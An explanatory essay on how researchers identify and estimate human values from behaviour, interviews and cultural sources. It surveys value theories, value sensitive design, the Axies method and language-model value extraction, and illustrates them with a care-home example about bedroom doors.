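# Identifying human values from behaviour and from books, films and traditions

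## What is being looked for, and in what evidence

Value identification means finding which values are relevant in a given setting, such as a hospital ward or a town council. Value estimation means finding how a person or group ranks or weighs those values. Both draw on what people do and say, and on what their culture has left in books, films, folklore and customs. Psychologists have studied values with questionnaires since the 1930s, as Steinert recounts in *Psychology and Value* (2023). Computer scientists took up the subject much later because they wanted AI systems to act in line with what people care about, a goal they call value alignment. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 papers on value alignment and found that publication began in earnest only around 2015.

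### Four terms and one school run

A parent has to bring her children to school and then get to a meeting at work. She owns a bicycle and a car, and this morning she takes the car. (The case comes, slightly altered, from Tzeng and Dignum's *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025).)

At the very least, she preferred the car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". A preference ranks options but doesn't include the reasons for the ranking. In the entry's example, whether someone would rather have a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether they want warmth, a shelter or a sculpture, so an observer who learns only that they took the wood learns little about them.

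A value is an abstract concern, such as privacy or loyalty, that guides what people do and how they judge what others do. The parent may care about the environment, her children's safety in traffic, and being reliable at work. Schwartz (2022), a psychologist whose theory of values is among the most widely used, holds that values apply across actions and situations, while norms and attitudes usually concern specific ones. If the parent cares about the environment at the bicycle shed, we would expect her to show some of that concern at the supermarket too. Schwartz adds that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and notice them when an option would serve one cherished value at the expense of another.

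A value system is the relative importance that one person or group gives to several values. Milton Rokeach, whose theory Schwartz later refined, assumed that every value ranks either above or below every other, but Schwartz, as Steinert notes, allows ties. Either way, a value system ranks values and a preference ranks options, and the two can seem to conflict. This morning the parent prefers the car to the bicycle, yet her value system may well rank the environment above punctuality. Tzeng and Dignum explain how both can hold. Cycling might make her late, and lateness might reduce her motivation to support an environmental policy at her company, which would help the environment far more than one car ride harms it.

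Now suppose that nearly all the parents at this school cycle, and that anyone who drives gets disapproving looks at the gate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms. On her account, people follow a social norm because they believe that others follow it and that others think they ought to, and they prefer to conform only if both beliefs hold. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is common but isn't a social norm, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did. If the parent cycles tomorrow only because of the looks, an observer learns about the norm at the school but almost nothing about her concern for the environment.

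Norms can also differ greatly from people's private views. In one study the entry cites, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Asking them about "people here" would have produced the wrong answer.

### Three steps, of which two concern us

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three steps. Identification finds the values relevant to a context, estimation determines how each person concerned prioritises them, and aggregation combines the individual value systems into one for the group. The sections that follow cover the first two. Aggregation belongs largely to voting theory and ethics. One can look for the consensus closest to the majority, or for the one that minimises the distance to the person furthest from it, and more observation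 cannot settle which is fairer.

The order matters because a mistake in choosing the list of values carries over unnoticed into the estimates based on it. If the list for the school run contains only the environment and punctuality, every car journey will count as evidence for punctuality, including those the parent made because a lorry had frightened her youngest the week before. Liscio and colleagues note that researchers have hardly explored how the choice of list affects the later estimates. They also find ready-made lists of basic values too generic for practical use.

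Context complicates both steps. In their example, a person who generally puts freedom above safety reverses the order during a pandemic. Her values may have changed, or they may always have been more complicated than the simple ranking suggested. The second reading seems better in most cases, but if it is right, an estimate made in one setting gives only weak grounds for a prediction in another.

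### Two kinds of evidence

The first kind of evidence is behaviour in a broad sense, which for Liscio and colleagues includes both actions and the justifications people give for their choices. They distrust questionnaires used alone because direct questions about values often bring incomplete, hypothetical answers that do not match real life. They also distrust actions alone because the values behind an action usually stay implicit. A justification given for a real choice partly avoids both problems. The parent who says "I'd have been late", for example, has considerably narrowed the range of values that could explain the choice.

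She may still be wrong about herself, or tactful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on norms reports that people who donate blood, give money to beggars or return lost wallets often play down their generosity and claim a selfish motive, apparently because they think others expect self-interest of them. Justifications, then, are subject to social norms like any other behaviour.

The second kind of evidence is the cultural source, which is any book, film, tale, proverb, custom or record used as evidence of a group's values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made an early and optimistic case for how much of this material there is in an essay for Edge, an online magazine. He argued that evidence of how people act is abundant, since it includes "most of what has been written, filmed, or observed directly". The same material also shows people's attitudes to what others do, which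 Russell thought crucial. Detective novels, for example, contain many murders, and a reader who only counted them could wrongly conclude that people approve of murder. The evidence of values is in the other characters' horror and the detective's persistence. Russell compared this with customary international law, where lawyers count what states habitually do only when the states act from a sense of obligation.

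Russell did not think the problem was easy, writing that people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed" and that their values vary by region. But he thought it was no harder in principle than learning how the rest of the world works. That comparison is open to question. Astronomers can usually check a prediction about a planet against the next observation, but someone studying values can predict every school run correctly and still be wrong about the reasons for it.

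After a decade of research in the field, two questions were still open in 2025, according to Tzeng and Dignum: how to identify values in real-world situations, and which values are relevant to a given context. They name the same range of sources as Russell, from direct observation to books, movies and cultural traditions, and give reasons to expect difficulty. Different values can lead to the same behaviour, as both formal proofs and examples show. Values also support and oppose one another, so one act may reflect several at once. Finally, whoever interprets the evidence brings their own reading to it.

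Tzeng and Dignum add that people compromise on their values in the short term. In one of their examples, an employee who values honesty keeps some information from a client during negotiations because her manager tells her to. In another, someone who cares about the environment drives to work in a storm and makes up for it by leaving the car at home at the weekend. An observer who saw only the negotiations or the day of the storm would conclude that these people cared little about honesty or the environment. Tzeng and Dignum argue that over a longer period people tend to return to acting on their values. If so, the length of the record matters as well as its detail, but the paper offers these examples only as illustrations and does not measure how long a record would have to be.

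### Preferences in place of values

Much of the research on AI alignment avoids these difficulties by working with preferences and calling them values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, published in August 2026, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues measured how common this is. They took four highly cited papers, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that discuss value alignment more than in passing. Two team members read and scored each of the 94. In 82% of them, the researchers treated preferences as values. Only 9% based values on principles, meaning ideals or standards such as truth or human rights. In 79% the researchers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and in 91% they did not say whose values they meant.

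The sample was likely to lean towards preferences because it consists of papers that cite four starting papers, all from the line of work that trains AI systems on human feedback, often on people's choices between two outputs. The scoring also involved judgement. The readers agreed about 85% of the time on the question of preferences or principles, but a measure that discounts agreement by chance (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) was only 0.37. The exact percentage therefore deserves less weight than the gap between 82 and 9. McKinlay and colleagues, who drew their papers from a different database, found a related vagueness in how researchers defined value alignment itself. The definitions were often shallow, and some researchers gave none.

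*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the underlying view "preferentist". On this view, a system with one user should maximise the satisfaction of that user's preferences. The view is attractive because choices are easy to collect and count, and nobody has to define a value such as loyalty beforehand.

Preferences inferred from behaviour leave out the reasons behind a choice. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that such preferences mix values with impulse, addiction, passing fashion and social pressure, and offer no way to separate them. A person who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or is giving in to the people around her. The reasons behind disagreements are lost too. One group may want free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another that puts human dignity first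 may want limits on harmful speech, but a table of preferences contains only two opposite rankings, as it would if the groups differed merely in taste.

A second loss occurs when circumstances change. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) observes that preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options. If the city opens a safe cycle lane past the school, the parent may start to prefer the bicycle even though her values haven't changed. A system that had stored only "car ≻ bicycle" would have to learn her new preference from scratch.

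Economists have long known about the first problem and have proposed repairs, such as leaving out choices made under addiction or correcting preferences for known biases. Edelman and colleagues answer that each repair needs a judgement from outside the preferences, because preferences alone can't settle which conditions count as distorting. That seems right, though preferences can still be used as evidence. Their stronger point is about the choice of questions. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to ask about cases such as having to choose between telling the truth and being kind, or keeping a promise under pressure, and nobody would pick those cases without already having some idea of integrity. Even a researcher who only collects preferences has therefore done some value identification without writing it down.

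### What people value, and whether to follow it

If identification and estimation both succeed, they establish what certain people value. Whether an AI system should act on those values is a separate, moral question that a better estimate does not answer. An accurate study of a society that accepted slavery would have reported that acceptance, and a system that treated the report as an instruction would have helped keep people enslaved. The same problem arises with social norms, since many are harmful and some are unpopular even among the people who follow them.

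An example in Russell's essay helps to separate the two questions. A domestic robot watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about how desirable coffee is, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell then gives the robot the task of helping to maximise human values, which builds a yes to the moral question into its design. Researchers often take this step without comment. When Smart and colleagues scored whether each paper took the position that AI should follow human values, their agreement was hardly better than chance. This suggests that many papers leave their position unclear, though a badly worded question would have the same effect.

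Someone has to decide whom to observe before any observation starts, and that choice is part of the moral question. Tzeng and Dignum list the candidates: the direct users of a system, those who decide to deploy it, the people its decisions affect, the majority of the society, vulnerable groups, and policymakers. An observer who studies only the direct users leaves out most of these groups.

### A constructed case: the doors at night

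In a hypothetical care home, an AI assistant advises the night staff on whether to leave each resident's bedroom door open. An open door improves safety because a carer walking past can see or hear a fall, but it reduces privacy because anyone walking past can look in. The assistant has a log of which doors were open on which nights, and it can ask residents and staff for their reasons. It also has access to novels, films and sayings from the places where the residents grew up.

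One resident closes her door every night, which shows a preference (closed ≻ open) but not the reason for it. The most obvious explanation is that she values privacy, but the corridor light may keep her awake, or she may have slept behind a closed door for seventy years and never thought about it. Her neighbour leaves his door open because everyone on the corridor does, and he expects the others to find him unfriendly if he shuts it. His open door is evidence of a social norm, but little evidence of how he weighs safety. After a third resident falls, most of the doors on the corridor stay open for two weeks.

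Identification here means finding out whether only privacy and safety are at stake, or also sleep, dignity and company. Estimation means finding out how each resident weighs these values, and whether those two weeks reflect a lasting change or a fright. Even if both succeed, the moral question remains, because the woman with the closed door may put privacy far above safety, fully aware of the risk, while her daughter and the night nurse both want the door open.

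## Deciding which values to look for

The care home can use an existing list of values or make its own. An existing list saves time and lets the home compare its residents with people studied elsewhere. If the home makes its own list, the entries may mean little outside the building. The choice depends on how well general values describe what happens at a resident's bedroom door at night.

### Ten values in a circle

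The best-known ready-made list comes from Schwartz, who argues in *Basic Human Values* that people in all cultures recognise ten basic values. He began with theory, asking which goals would arise because any society has to meet its members' bodily needs, coordinate their dealings with one another and keep the group going. He then tested the result with a questionnaire in which people rate several dozen items, such as wealth, equality or an exciting life, as guiding principles in their lives, from "opposed to my values" to "of supreme importance".

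The analysis measures which ratings rise and fall together. In a typical sample, people who rate wealth highly also tend to rate authority highly and equality lower than others do. Multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique, turns these correlations into a map on which strongly correlated items lie close together. If the theory is right, the items for each value occupy one region, and the regions form a circle in a predicted order. The order is self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control over others), security, conformity together with tradition, benevolence (the welfare of people close by), universalism (the welfare of everyone, and of nature), and back to self-direction.

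Neighbouring values on the circle are compatible, so a single act can often serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict, and Schwartz names power against universalism and tradition against hedonism as conflicts that people experience nearly everywhere. This structure is useful to an observer because evidence can contradict it. If an estimate shows a resident ranking both stimulation and security at the very top, either she is unusual or the estimate is wrong.

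*An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) cites findings from 82 countries in support of the theory. Individuals differ a great deal in their priorities, but most groups, on average, rank the values in a similar order. So in the care home, a resident's country of origin is a poor guide to how she ranks the ten values.

One objection to the claim of universality is that the predicted circle did not appear in some samples, notably from sub-Saharan Africa and from rural areas of poorer countries. Schwartz and his colleagues blamed the abstract wording of the first questionnaire and wrote a second with short portraits of people, asking "how much is this person like you?", which gave better results. Another objection is that the number ten is partly a convention. Schwartz treats values as a continuum, and *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) divided the same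 circle into 19 values. In 15 samples from 10 countries, with 6,059 people, the researchers could tell the 19 apart, and each correlated differently with other things they measured.

A more serious problem is that a questionnaire with fixed items cannot reveal a value that its designers left out. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) accept the evidence that people share some fundamental values, but add that new technologies keep producing new ones. They also report from their fieldwork that firefighters in Costa Rica and Catalonia held categorically different values. This is a remark rather than a measurement, but it fits the complaint in the 2023 overview by Liscio and colleagues that experts drew up the general lists of values without the active participation of the people concerned.

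The night nurse wants a resident's bedroom door open in case the resident falls, but the resident wants it closed because a neighbour wanders at night. Both want security, so classifying their reasons by the ten values would put them under the same heading and hide the disagreement.

### Five moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed from the early 2000s, deals only with moral judgement. According to the theory, people everywhere are born prepared to acquire a few kinds of moral intuition, and each culture builds on some more than others. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (a sense that some things are pure and others degrading). Haidt and his colleagues looked for concerns that appear both in anthropologists' accounts of many societies and in evolutionary explanations of social behaviour.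 Their questionnaire asks people how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is wrong, such as whether somebody suffered or whether somebody disrespected authority. In the United States, liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives drew more evenly on all five.

The theory helps researchers who think of morality as care and fairness notice loyalty and sanctity, which they might otherwise overlook. Its universality is disputed too. The five-part structure has fitted the answers poorly in many countries outside the West, and in 2023 Haidt's group split fairness into equality and proportionality, because people who want equal shares often differ from those who want shares in line with effort. The psychologist Kurt Gray and others argue that the separate foundations do not exist, and that people condemn disloyalty or impurity because they perceive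 some harm in it. The list also leaves out everything people care about but do not consider moral, such as a resident's wish to keep out the light when she shuts her door.

Lists like these work well for comparing countries, which requires looking for the same values in each. They also suit software that detects values in text, such as the system *Value Lens* (de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, 2025) describes, because the values to detect must be specified beforehand. For one corridor in one building, they work better as a check on a list made there.

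### Starting from the people concerned

Value sensitive design is the oldest organised method for making such a list. The computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing it for technology designers in the 1990s. They define a value broadly, as what a person or group considers important in life, and divide the work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Designers repeat these investigations, using each to correct the others.

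In a conceptual investigation, the designers sit at a desk and ask whom the technology will affect, including people who never use it, and which values may be at stake for them. In the care home, the residents and the night staff deal with the assistant directly. Visitors, families and the resident across the corridor do not, but its advice affects them. The designers also write working definitions. Privacy, for example, may mean that nobody looks into the room, which an open door threatens. It may instead mean that the resident controls who learns what from the log of her door, and the assistant itself threatens that control.

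In the empirical investigation, designers explore these definitions with the people concerned through observation, surveys and interviews (some of which end in written value statements). They may use prompts, such as short scenarios about life with the finished system, because most people find it hard to think about values in the abstract. Liscio and colleagues cite a project that used sensory ethnography, a close study of what people see, hear and feel at home, to find the values of people using a smart energy system.

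In the technical investigation, the designers examine how the technology supports or obstructs each value, and what they could build instead. A door that is either open or shut forces residents to choose between privacy and safety. A floor sensor that detects falls would ease that conflict, but it would collect more information about the resident, so the designers would have to return to their second definition of privacy.

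The method is hard to scale. As Liscio and colleagues observe, it usually involves few stakeholders, because somebody has to guide each session. This is a serious problem for a national policy, though a minor one for a corridor of twenty residents. Value sensitive design also comes with a general set of values for designers to consider, so a hurried team can tick those off without discovering any others.

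### Drawing values out of what people wrote

Axies is a method for identifying values that starts from opinions people in the setting have already written down. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues introduced it in *Axies* (2021). In *What values should an agent align with?* (2022), they enlarged the evaluation and compared the resulting lists with Schwartz's ten values.

The opinions came from two Dutch public consultations in the spring of 2020. One asked which Covid-19 restrictions the government should lift and yielded 59,461 usable comments. The other asked residents of the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân about energy policy and yielded 3,221. Participants chose a set of policies within the limits the government faced and could comment to justify their choices. One participant who wanted nursing homes to readmit visitors wrote that loneliness was killing more people than the virus. A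 reader can infer a concern for mental health, although the participant named no value.

Nobody can read 60,000 comments carefully, so the software selects which ones each reader sees. It converts each comment *o* into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates *d*(*o*), the distance from *o* to the nearest comment already shown to the group or value this reader has already noted. It shows the comment with the highest *d*(*o*) next. Readers therefore keep seeing opinions unlike those already covered, and a long run of comments that adds no new values suggests that the list of values is nearly complete.

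Each annotator first reads alone, giving every value a name and some keywords. Three annotators then merge their lists. The software presents the two most similar values, the annotators who proposed them explain what they meant, and the group merges the values, rewords them to sharpen the difference, or leaves them unchanged. Finally, the group writes a goal for each value, explaining what holding it means in this setting. The goal for "economic prosperity", for example, was being able to afford what one needs. The individual reading took a little over an hour on average, and the merging took nearly two.

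Two groups of three did this for both consultations and produced four lists:

| Consultation | Group | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 1 | Well-being, safety, economic prosperity, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, autonomy, care, control |
| Covid-19 | 2 | Mental health, safety and health, economic security, acceptance of misbehaviour, pleasure, conformity, equality, belonging to a group, autonomy |
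| Energy | 1 | Community, distributional justice, distrust, effectiveness, energy independence, equal opportunities, guidance, innovation, landscape preservation, planning for rainy days, regional benefits, representation, support, sustainability |
| Energy | 2 | Community, fairness, free market economy, freedom, inevitability, initiative, involvement, local benefit, nature and landscape, organisational leadership, support, technical reliability, technological innovation |

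Two graduate students with a background in technology and policy then rated every value by how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about it. They did not know which list a value came from. In each setting, Covid and energy, the values listed for that setting scored well above those listed for the other and Schwartz's ten. The question favoured the specific lists, though, because a policymaker planning wind turbines will learn more from citizens' preferences about "landscape preservation" than about "hedonism".

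The more telling comparison used 72 people recruited online. They found Schwartz's values as clear as the Covid values and clearer than the energy values, as expected after decades of refinement. But when they labelled 100 comments from each consultation, they applied the values specific to that consultation more often and agreed with one another more. Agreement on Schwartz's values was poor, reaching a fair level for only two of the ten. A value can evidently be clear in the abstract but hard to recognise in a particular comment. The specific values did better only in relative terms, however, because agreement was low for all the lists.

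Liscio and colleagues checked whether different annotators would find the same values by comparing the comments that the two groups had labelled with each value. They measured the overlap between two values as the number of comments labelled with both, divided by the number labelled with either. Every value had some overlap with at least one value on the other group's list. This is a lenient standard, since a single shared comment satisfies it, and Liscio and colleagues ask for a better test. All six annotators were highly educated researchers working on values, aged between 20 and 35 and living in the Netherlands, so we can't infer from their agreement what a retired farmer or a nurse would have found in the same comments.

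The people who wrote the comments had no part in making the lists. A small group of experts decided what the comments meant, a limitation that Liscio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 overview. Residents' comments may also miss what health workers care about, because the two groups are in different positions.

### Letting a language model name the values

A language model can read all the material and propose names for the values itself. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest exercise of this kind in *Values in the Wild*, a study by the AI company Anthropic of conversations with its assistant Claude. They took 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement rather than facts. A Claude model then labelled the values that appeared on each side of these conversations.

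The researchers identified 3,307 distinct values for the assistant and 2,483 for the people. To organise the assistant's values, they converted each label into numbers representing its meaning, grouped similar labels automatically with k-means clustering, and named each group, editing the names by hand where necessary. They repeated this to produce 266 groups, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic (to do with knowledge), social, protective and personal values.

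The main product is thus a map of the values that Claude's answers display, not a survey of human values. The most frequent values, helpfulness and professionalism, each appeared in almost a quarter of the conversations, as one would expect of an assistant trained to be helpful. The counts for Claude and for its users aren't comparable, because the researchers included values that Claude's answers only implied but, to respect users' privacy, included only the values that users stated outright. For example, if someone planning a family reunion wrote that it should strengthen family bonds, the researchers counted "family bonds", but not a concern for relatives with little money that the person only implied by comparing a resort with a cheap campground.

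The most common human value was authenticity, which appeared in 3.8% of conversations. It came up most often in writing marketing material, fiction and job applications. Some of those people may value authenticity in life, but many probably wanted a text that sounded authentic.

A second study is closer to what the care home needs, because it starts from people's difficulties. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit, more than half of them from a forum for women. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town, with the benefits and drawbacks of each. They used the language model GPT-4o to name the main value behind each option, such as fulfilment for moving and stability for staying. They then grouped the 2,288 resulting names into 175 clusters, then 33, then four: exploration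 and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection.

These four closely match the four larger groups into which Schwartz sorts his ten values, and Chen and colleagues take the match as support for their framework. The support is weaker than it looks because the researchers set the number of top groups at four, and GPT-4o, which chose the names, was almost certainly trained on a lot of text about Schwartz.

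The most useful result for anyone drawing up a list of values is which ones people feel torn between. On the forums about friendship and the forums for men and women, security most often conflicted with respect, connection or commitment. In career advice, the usual conflict was between stability and growth. These results describe people's dilemmas as GPT-4o interpreted them, and they don't show which value people put first. The preference in the paper's title is that of three language models, which all favoured growth over connection when Chen and colleagues gave them the same dilemmas.

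Both teams had people check the labels. Reviewers accepted 98.8% of the values that Huang and colleagues extracted, and in the Reddit study two of the researchers both accepted 92% of a sample of 800. But the Reddit reviewers judged whether the model's label and explanation were appropriate, and it is much easier to accept a plausible label than to choose the same one independently. Chen and colleagues also concede that an option seldom expresses only one value. Large collections are therefore best used as a source of candidates. Among the 3,307 labels, autonomy appears as patient autonomy, learner autonomy and team autonomy, and patient autonomy is worth trying out on the corridor.

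### A list for the doors at night

Suppose the care home asks residents, families and staff why particular doors were open or closed, and uses the general lists only to jog its memory. Medicine has a short list of its own, which Osman and d'Inverno are working to formalise with doctors at a hospital in Barcelona: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. The first two are too broad here, because both an open door and an undisturbed night do a resident good. Autonomy and justice survive in narrower forms. A first list of context-specific values, that is, values named and defined for this one setting, might look like this:

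| Value | Meaning on this corridor | An act that harms it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The resident decides who can see into her room | A carer leaves the door open while she undresses |
| Discretion | She knows who reads the log of her door and can object | The home sends the log to her daughter without asking |
| Safety | Somebody notices a fall within minutes | The door stays shut all night and nobody checks |
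| Rest | Light and noise from the corridor don't wake her | Staff talk outside her open door at three in the morning |
| Company | She can see or hear other people when she wants to | Staff close every door at nine |
| Autonomy | She chooses, and can change her mind | The home imposes one rule on the whole corridor |
| Fair attention | Carers divide their time according to need | Carers look in only where the door is open |

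A good list leaves out nothing important. To test this, the home can sort a fresh batch of reasons under the seven headings and see whether any don't fit. As in Axies, it can stop checking when new reasons no longer change the list. This only works for people who give reasons. A resident with dementia may never give one, so the list can look complete even if it misses her concerns, and somebody has to look for those separately.

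People must also be able to tell the entries apart. When Liscio and colleagues asked how distinguishable two values were on a scale from 1 to 5, Schwartz's conformity and tradition scored 1.67, while self-direction and conformity scored 5. The table leaves out dignity for this reason. If residents use the word to mean not being seen undressed, privacy covers it, and if they mean not being overruled, autonomy does. If they mean the way a carer speaks to them on entering, dignity needs its own line. Two values may still be distinct even if they often appear together in the data, as safety and company do whenever a door is open. It is better to look for a case where only one is present. A fall sensor behind a closed door provides safety without company, so the two belong on separate lines.

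Finally, each definition has to be concrete enough to judge an act by. In Osman and d'Inverno's example of an app through which neighbours help one another, fairness meant that nobody asks for more help than they give, which a computer can check. That definition didn't work for an imagined group of volunteers supporting older people, because the older people mostly receive help. Fairness there had to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Such a definition is the start of a grounding, a rule for how far each option in a setting promotes or harms a given value. Without one, the two groups could have agreed that fairness matters while disagreeing about which acts are fair.

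Problems with a list of values usually show up when people use it. If more and more reasons fit none of the values, or a prediction keeps failing, that suggests a value is missing. If the home has put a resident's closed door down to privacy, and she opens it as soon as staff dim the corridor lights, the list probably lacked rest. Liscio and colleagues recommend a similar check in their 2023 overview. When a person's estimated values differ noticeably from everyone else's, the first possibility they raise is that the list omits something she cares about, and the second is that someone has misread her behaviour.

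Vague or badly named entries show different signs. In the energy consultation, people found "distrust" the least clear value. It was defined as the view that governments and large companies should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems, which is closer to self-reliance. "Control", from one of the Covid lists, scored low for usefulness in its own setting and higher in the energy setting, which suggests that its wording was too broad. If carers and residents cite the same value, one group for opening the door and the other for closing it, the entry may need splitting, as "security" did.

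An entry that nobody uses is harder to interpret. It may be left over from a general list, as Schwartz's stimulation and tradition would have been in the energy consultation, where they matched almost nothing people wrote. Or it may name a value that people don't mention because they take it for granted. If the home had collected its reasons in the month before the third resident fell, safety might hardly have come up.

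## Observing people in the setting

The care home's door log records only whether a door was open or closed each night. Using this as evidence about privacy, safety or rest requires several other facts that a door sensor can't detect.

### What to write down

A closed door shows a preference only if the resident could have left it open, so the observer has to record the options she had and the drawbacks of each, such as effort or risk. A resident who gets out of bed with a walking frame to shut her door makes more effort than one who asks the carer to shut it on the way out, so her closed door is stronger evidence that she cares about what closing it gives her. If she has a fall sensor, closing the door reduces her safety only slightly, so her choice is almost no evidence of how she ranks safety against privacy.

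Social norms can make people behave differently depending on who is watching. A man who keeps his door open so that his neighbours won't think him unfriendly may shut it in a week when half the corridor is away. An observer who noted who was around can compare that week with one when most of the neighbours were home.

Knowing why someone does something helps to separate the values that a single act can serve. In an example from the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), going to church might express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at once, and an observer can't distinguish these values by counting how often someone attends.

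An entry for one night might look like this:

| Item | Entry | How it affects the interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Open, ajar or closed; staff had not fixed the door | The state of a fixed door is the staff's choice |
| Costs | Closing it meant getting up with her frame; leaving it open let in the corridor light | She went to some trouble |
| Who was watching | One carer, no neighbours | Pressure from neighbours is unlikely |
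| Choice | Closed at 21:40, by the resident herself | Carers close some doors on their rounds |
| Reason given | "That light gets right in my eyes" | Suggests rest rather than privacy |

The observer should record the reason in the resident's own words and write any interpretation separately. If the observer writes only "wanted privacy", later readers can't tell that the resident was talking about a light.

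### Watching, visiting and asking why

In field observation, a researcher spends time in the setting and takes notes on ordinary events. She might sit in the corridor from nine until midnight on a dozen evenings, including weekends, when there are fewer staff. Fixing the hours in advance helps, because otherwise she will tend to write down the memorable evenings. If a colleague takes notes independently on some of the same evenings, the differences between the two sets of notes show how much the record depends on the observer.

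Residents may shut their doors because the observer, a stranger, is sitting outside. They will probably get used to her, so the notes from the first few evenings should count for less. She also can't see what happens behind a closed door, which is often much of the reason for closing it.

Sensory ethnography partly solves this by having people show the researcher around their own rooms, demonstrate how they make each one comfortable and describe what they notice as they do it, often on video. Sanna Tuomela, Netta Iivari and Rauli Svento used it in 2019 in the smart energy project that Liscio and colleagues cite. The method suits energy use because much of it depends on things people feel but rarely put into words, such as a draught at floor level or the hum of a machine at night. Someone who would tell an interviewer that she heats the house "normally" might explain, when standing in the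 hall, that she keeps it warm so that visitors feel welcome. In the care home, a researcher could sit with a resident in her room at ten in the evening, with the door first open and then closed, and ask what has changed. The visits take a lot of time, and people may tidy their rooms and change their habits for the researcher.

Researchers can also get closer to the moment of choice by asking people about their behaviour as it happens. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, questioned 374 people seven times a day for a week. Each time, participants described in their own words what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and rated how important nine values had been to them during it, which produced a record of 9,416 acts. The researchers distinguish a value trait, which is what matters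 to a person in general, from a value state, which is what matters to them in one situation. A woman who cares a great deal about helping others is not helping anyone while she brushes her teeth, and an observer who sees her then shouldn't conclude that she cares less about it. The method leaves little time for memory to distort the answers, but the ratings are still people's own accounts of their motives. Being questioned seven times a day would also be too much for some residents.

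Laddering is an interview method that traces a concrete choice to the value behind it by repeatedly asking why something matters. Market researchers developed it in the 1980s from a technique in clinical psychology. Suppose an interviewer asks a resident why she closes her door, and she answers that the corridor light comes in. Asked why that matters, she says, "I wake up, and then I'm awake till five." Asked why that is a problem, she says, "I'm no use in the morning. The girl has to do my buttons." When the interviewer asks why she minds that, she says, "I've always dressed myself," which suggests that she values her independence.

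After the first answer, the interviewer would have written down "rest". The last answer is about independence. The home's list of seven values doesn't include independence, because autonomy there means choosing whether the door is open. The practical advice changes too, since a resident who cares about dressing herself may also want easier buttons.

Laddering is biased towards lofty answers because almost any habit leads to happiness or freedom if the interviewer asks "why" often enough. A polite resident may also invent a step to satisfy the interviewer. The interviewer can check a ladder by going back down it, for example by asking whether the resident would leave the door open if the light were off. If the resident says no, something is missing from the ladder.

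When a resident can't answer such questions, staff often turn to her family. Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, compared people's ratings of their own values with ratings by others who knew them well. For four broad groups of values, the median correlation was 0.47, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it was above 0.65 after correction for measurement error. A daughter's account is therefore useful. But she can know that her mother is traditional without knowing what her mother wants at bedtime, and the daughter may want the door open for her own peace of mind.

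### How closely behaviour follows values

All these methods assume that people's values affect what they do. The best-known test of this assumption is Bardi and Schwartz's *Values and Behavior* (2003). For each of Schwartz's ten values, they chose in advance some common behaviours that ought to express it, such as observing traditional holidays for tradition. They then compared how important people said each value was with how often the same people did those things.

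Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviour, hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. According to *Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?*, which summarises the evidence from a sample of undergraduates, the correlations exceeded 0.62 for tradition, and also for hedonism and stimulation combined.

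A correlation of 0.62 is high for psychology, but it leaves a lot of room for error about any one person. With a correlation *r*, knowing someone's behaviour reduces the typical error in guessing her value to √(1 − *r*²) of what it would otherwise be. For *r* = 0.62 this is about 0.78, so even the strongest links reduce the error by only about a fifth.

The participants also reported their own behaviour, and someone who has just called tradition important may remember observing more holidays. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* warns that values are more closely related to the behaviour people report than to what they do or what others see them do. However, the associations in Bardi and Schwartz's work remained strong when partners or peers rated the behaviour. Self-reporting therefore can't be the only reason for the associations, although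 a partner's ratings may be influenced by knowing what the person claims to value.

Later research suggests that the choice of behaviours made the results look stronger than they should have. In another study in the same article, Skimina and colleagues took 209 everyday activities from an inventory that wasn't designed with values in mind, and asked 703 people how often they did each. They found clear behavioural signs for only four of 19 values: independent thought, stimulation, tradition and care for nature. Six more had weak signs, mostly activities that people who held the value avoided, and nine had none worth noting. Personal security, the value closest to what an open bedroom door protects, was among the nine.

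Behaviours chosen to match a value are better indicators of it outside the usual samples too. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, 11 of the 19 values correlated more strongly with their own set of behaviours than with any of the other 18 sets, when we would expect about one by chance. So the links are real, but an observer who starts from an arbitrary act will often find no value linked to it.

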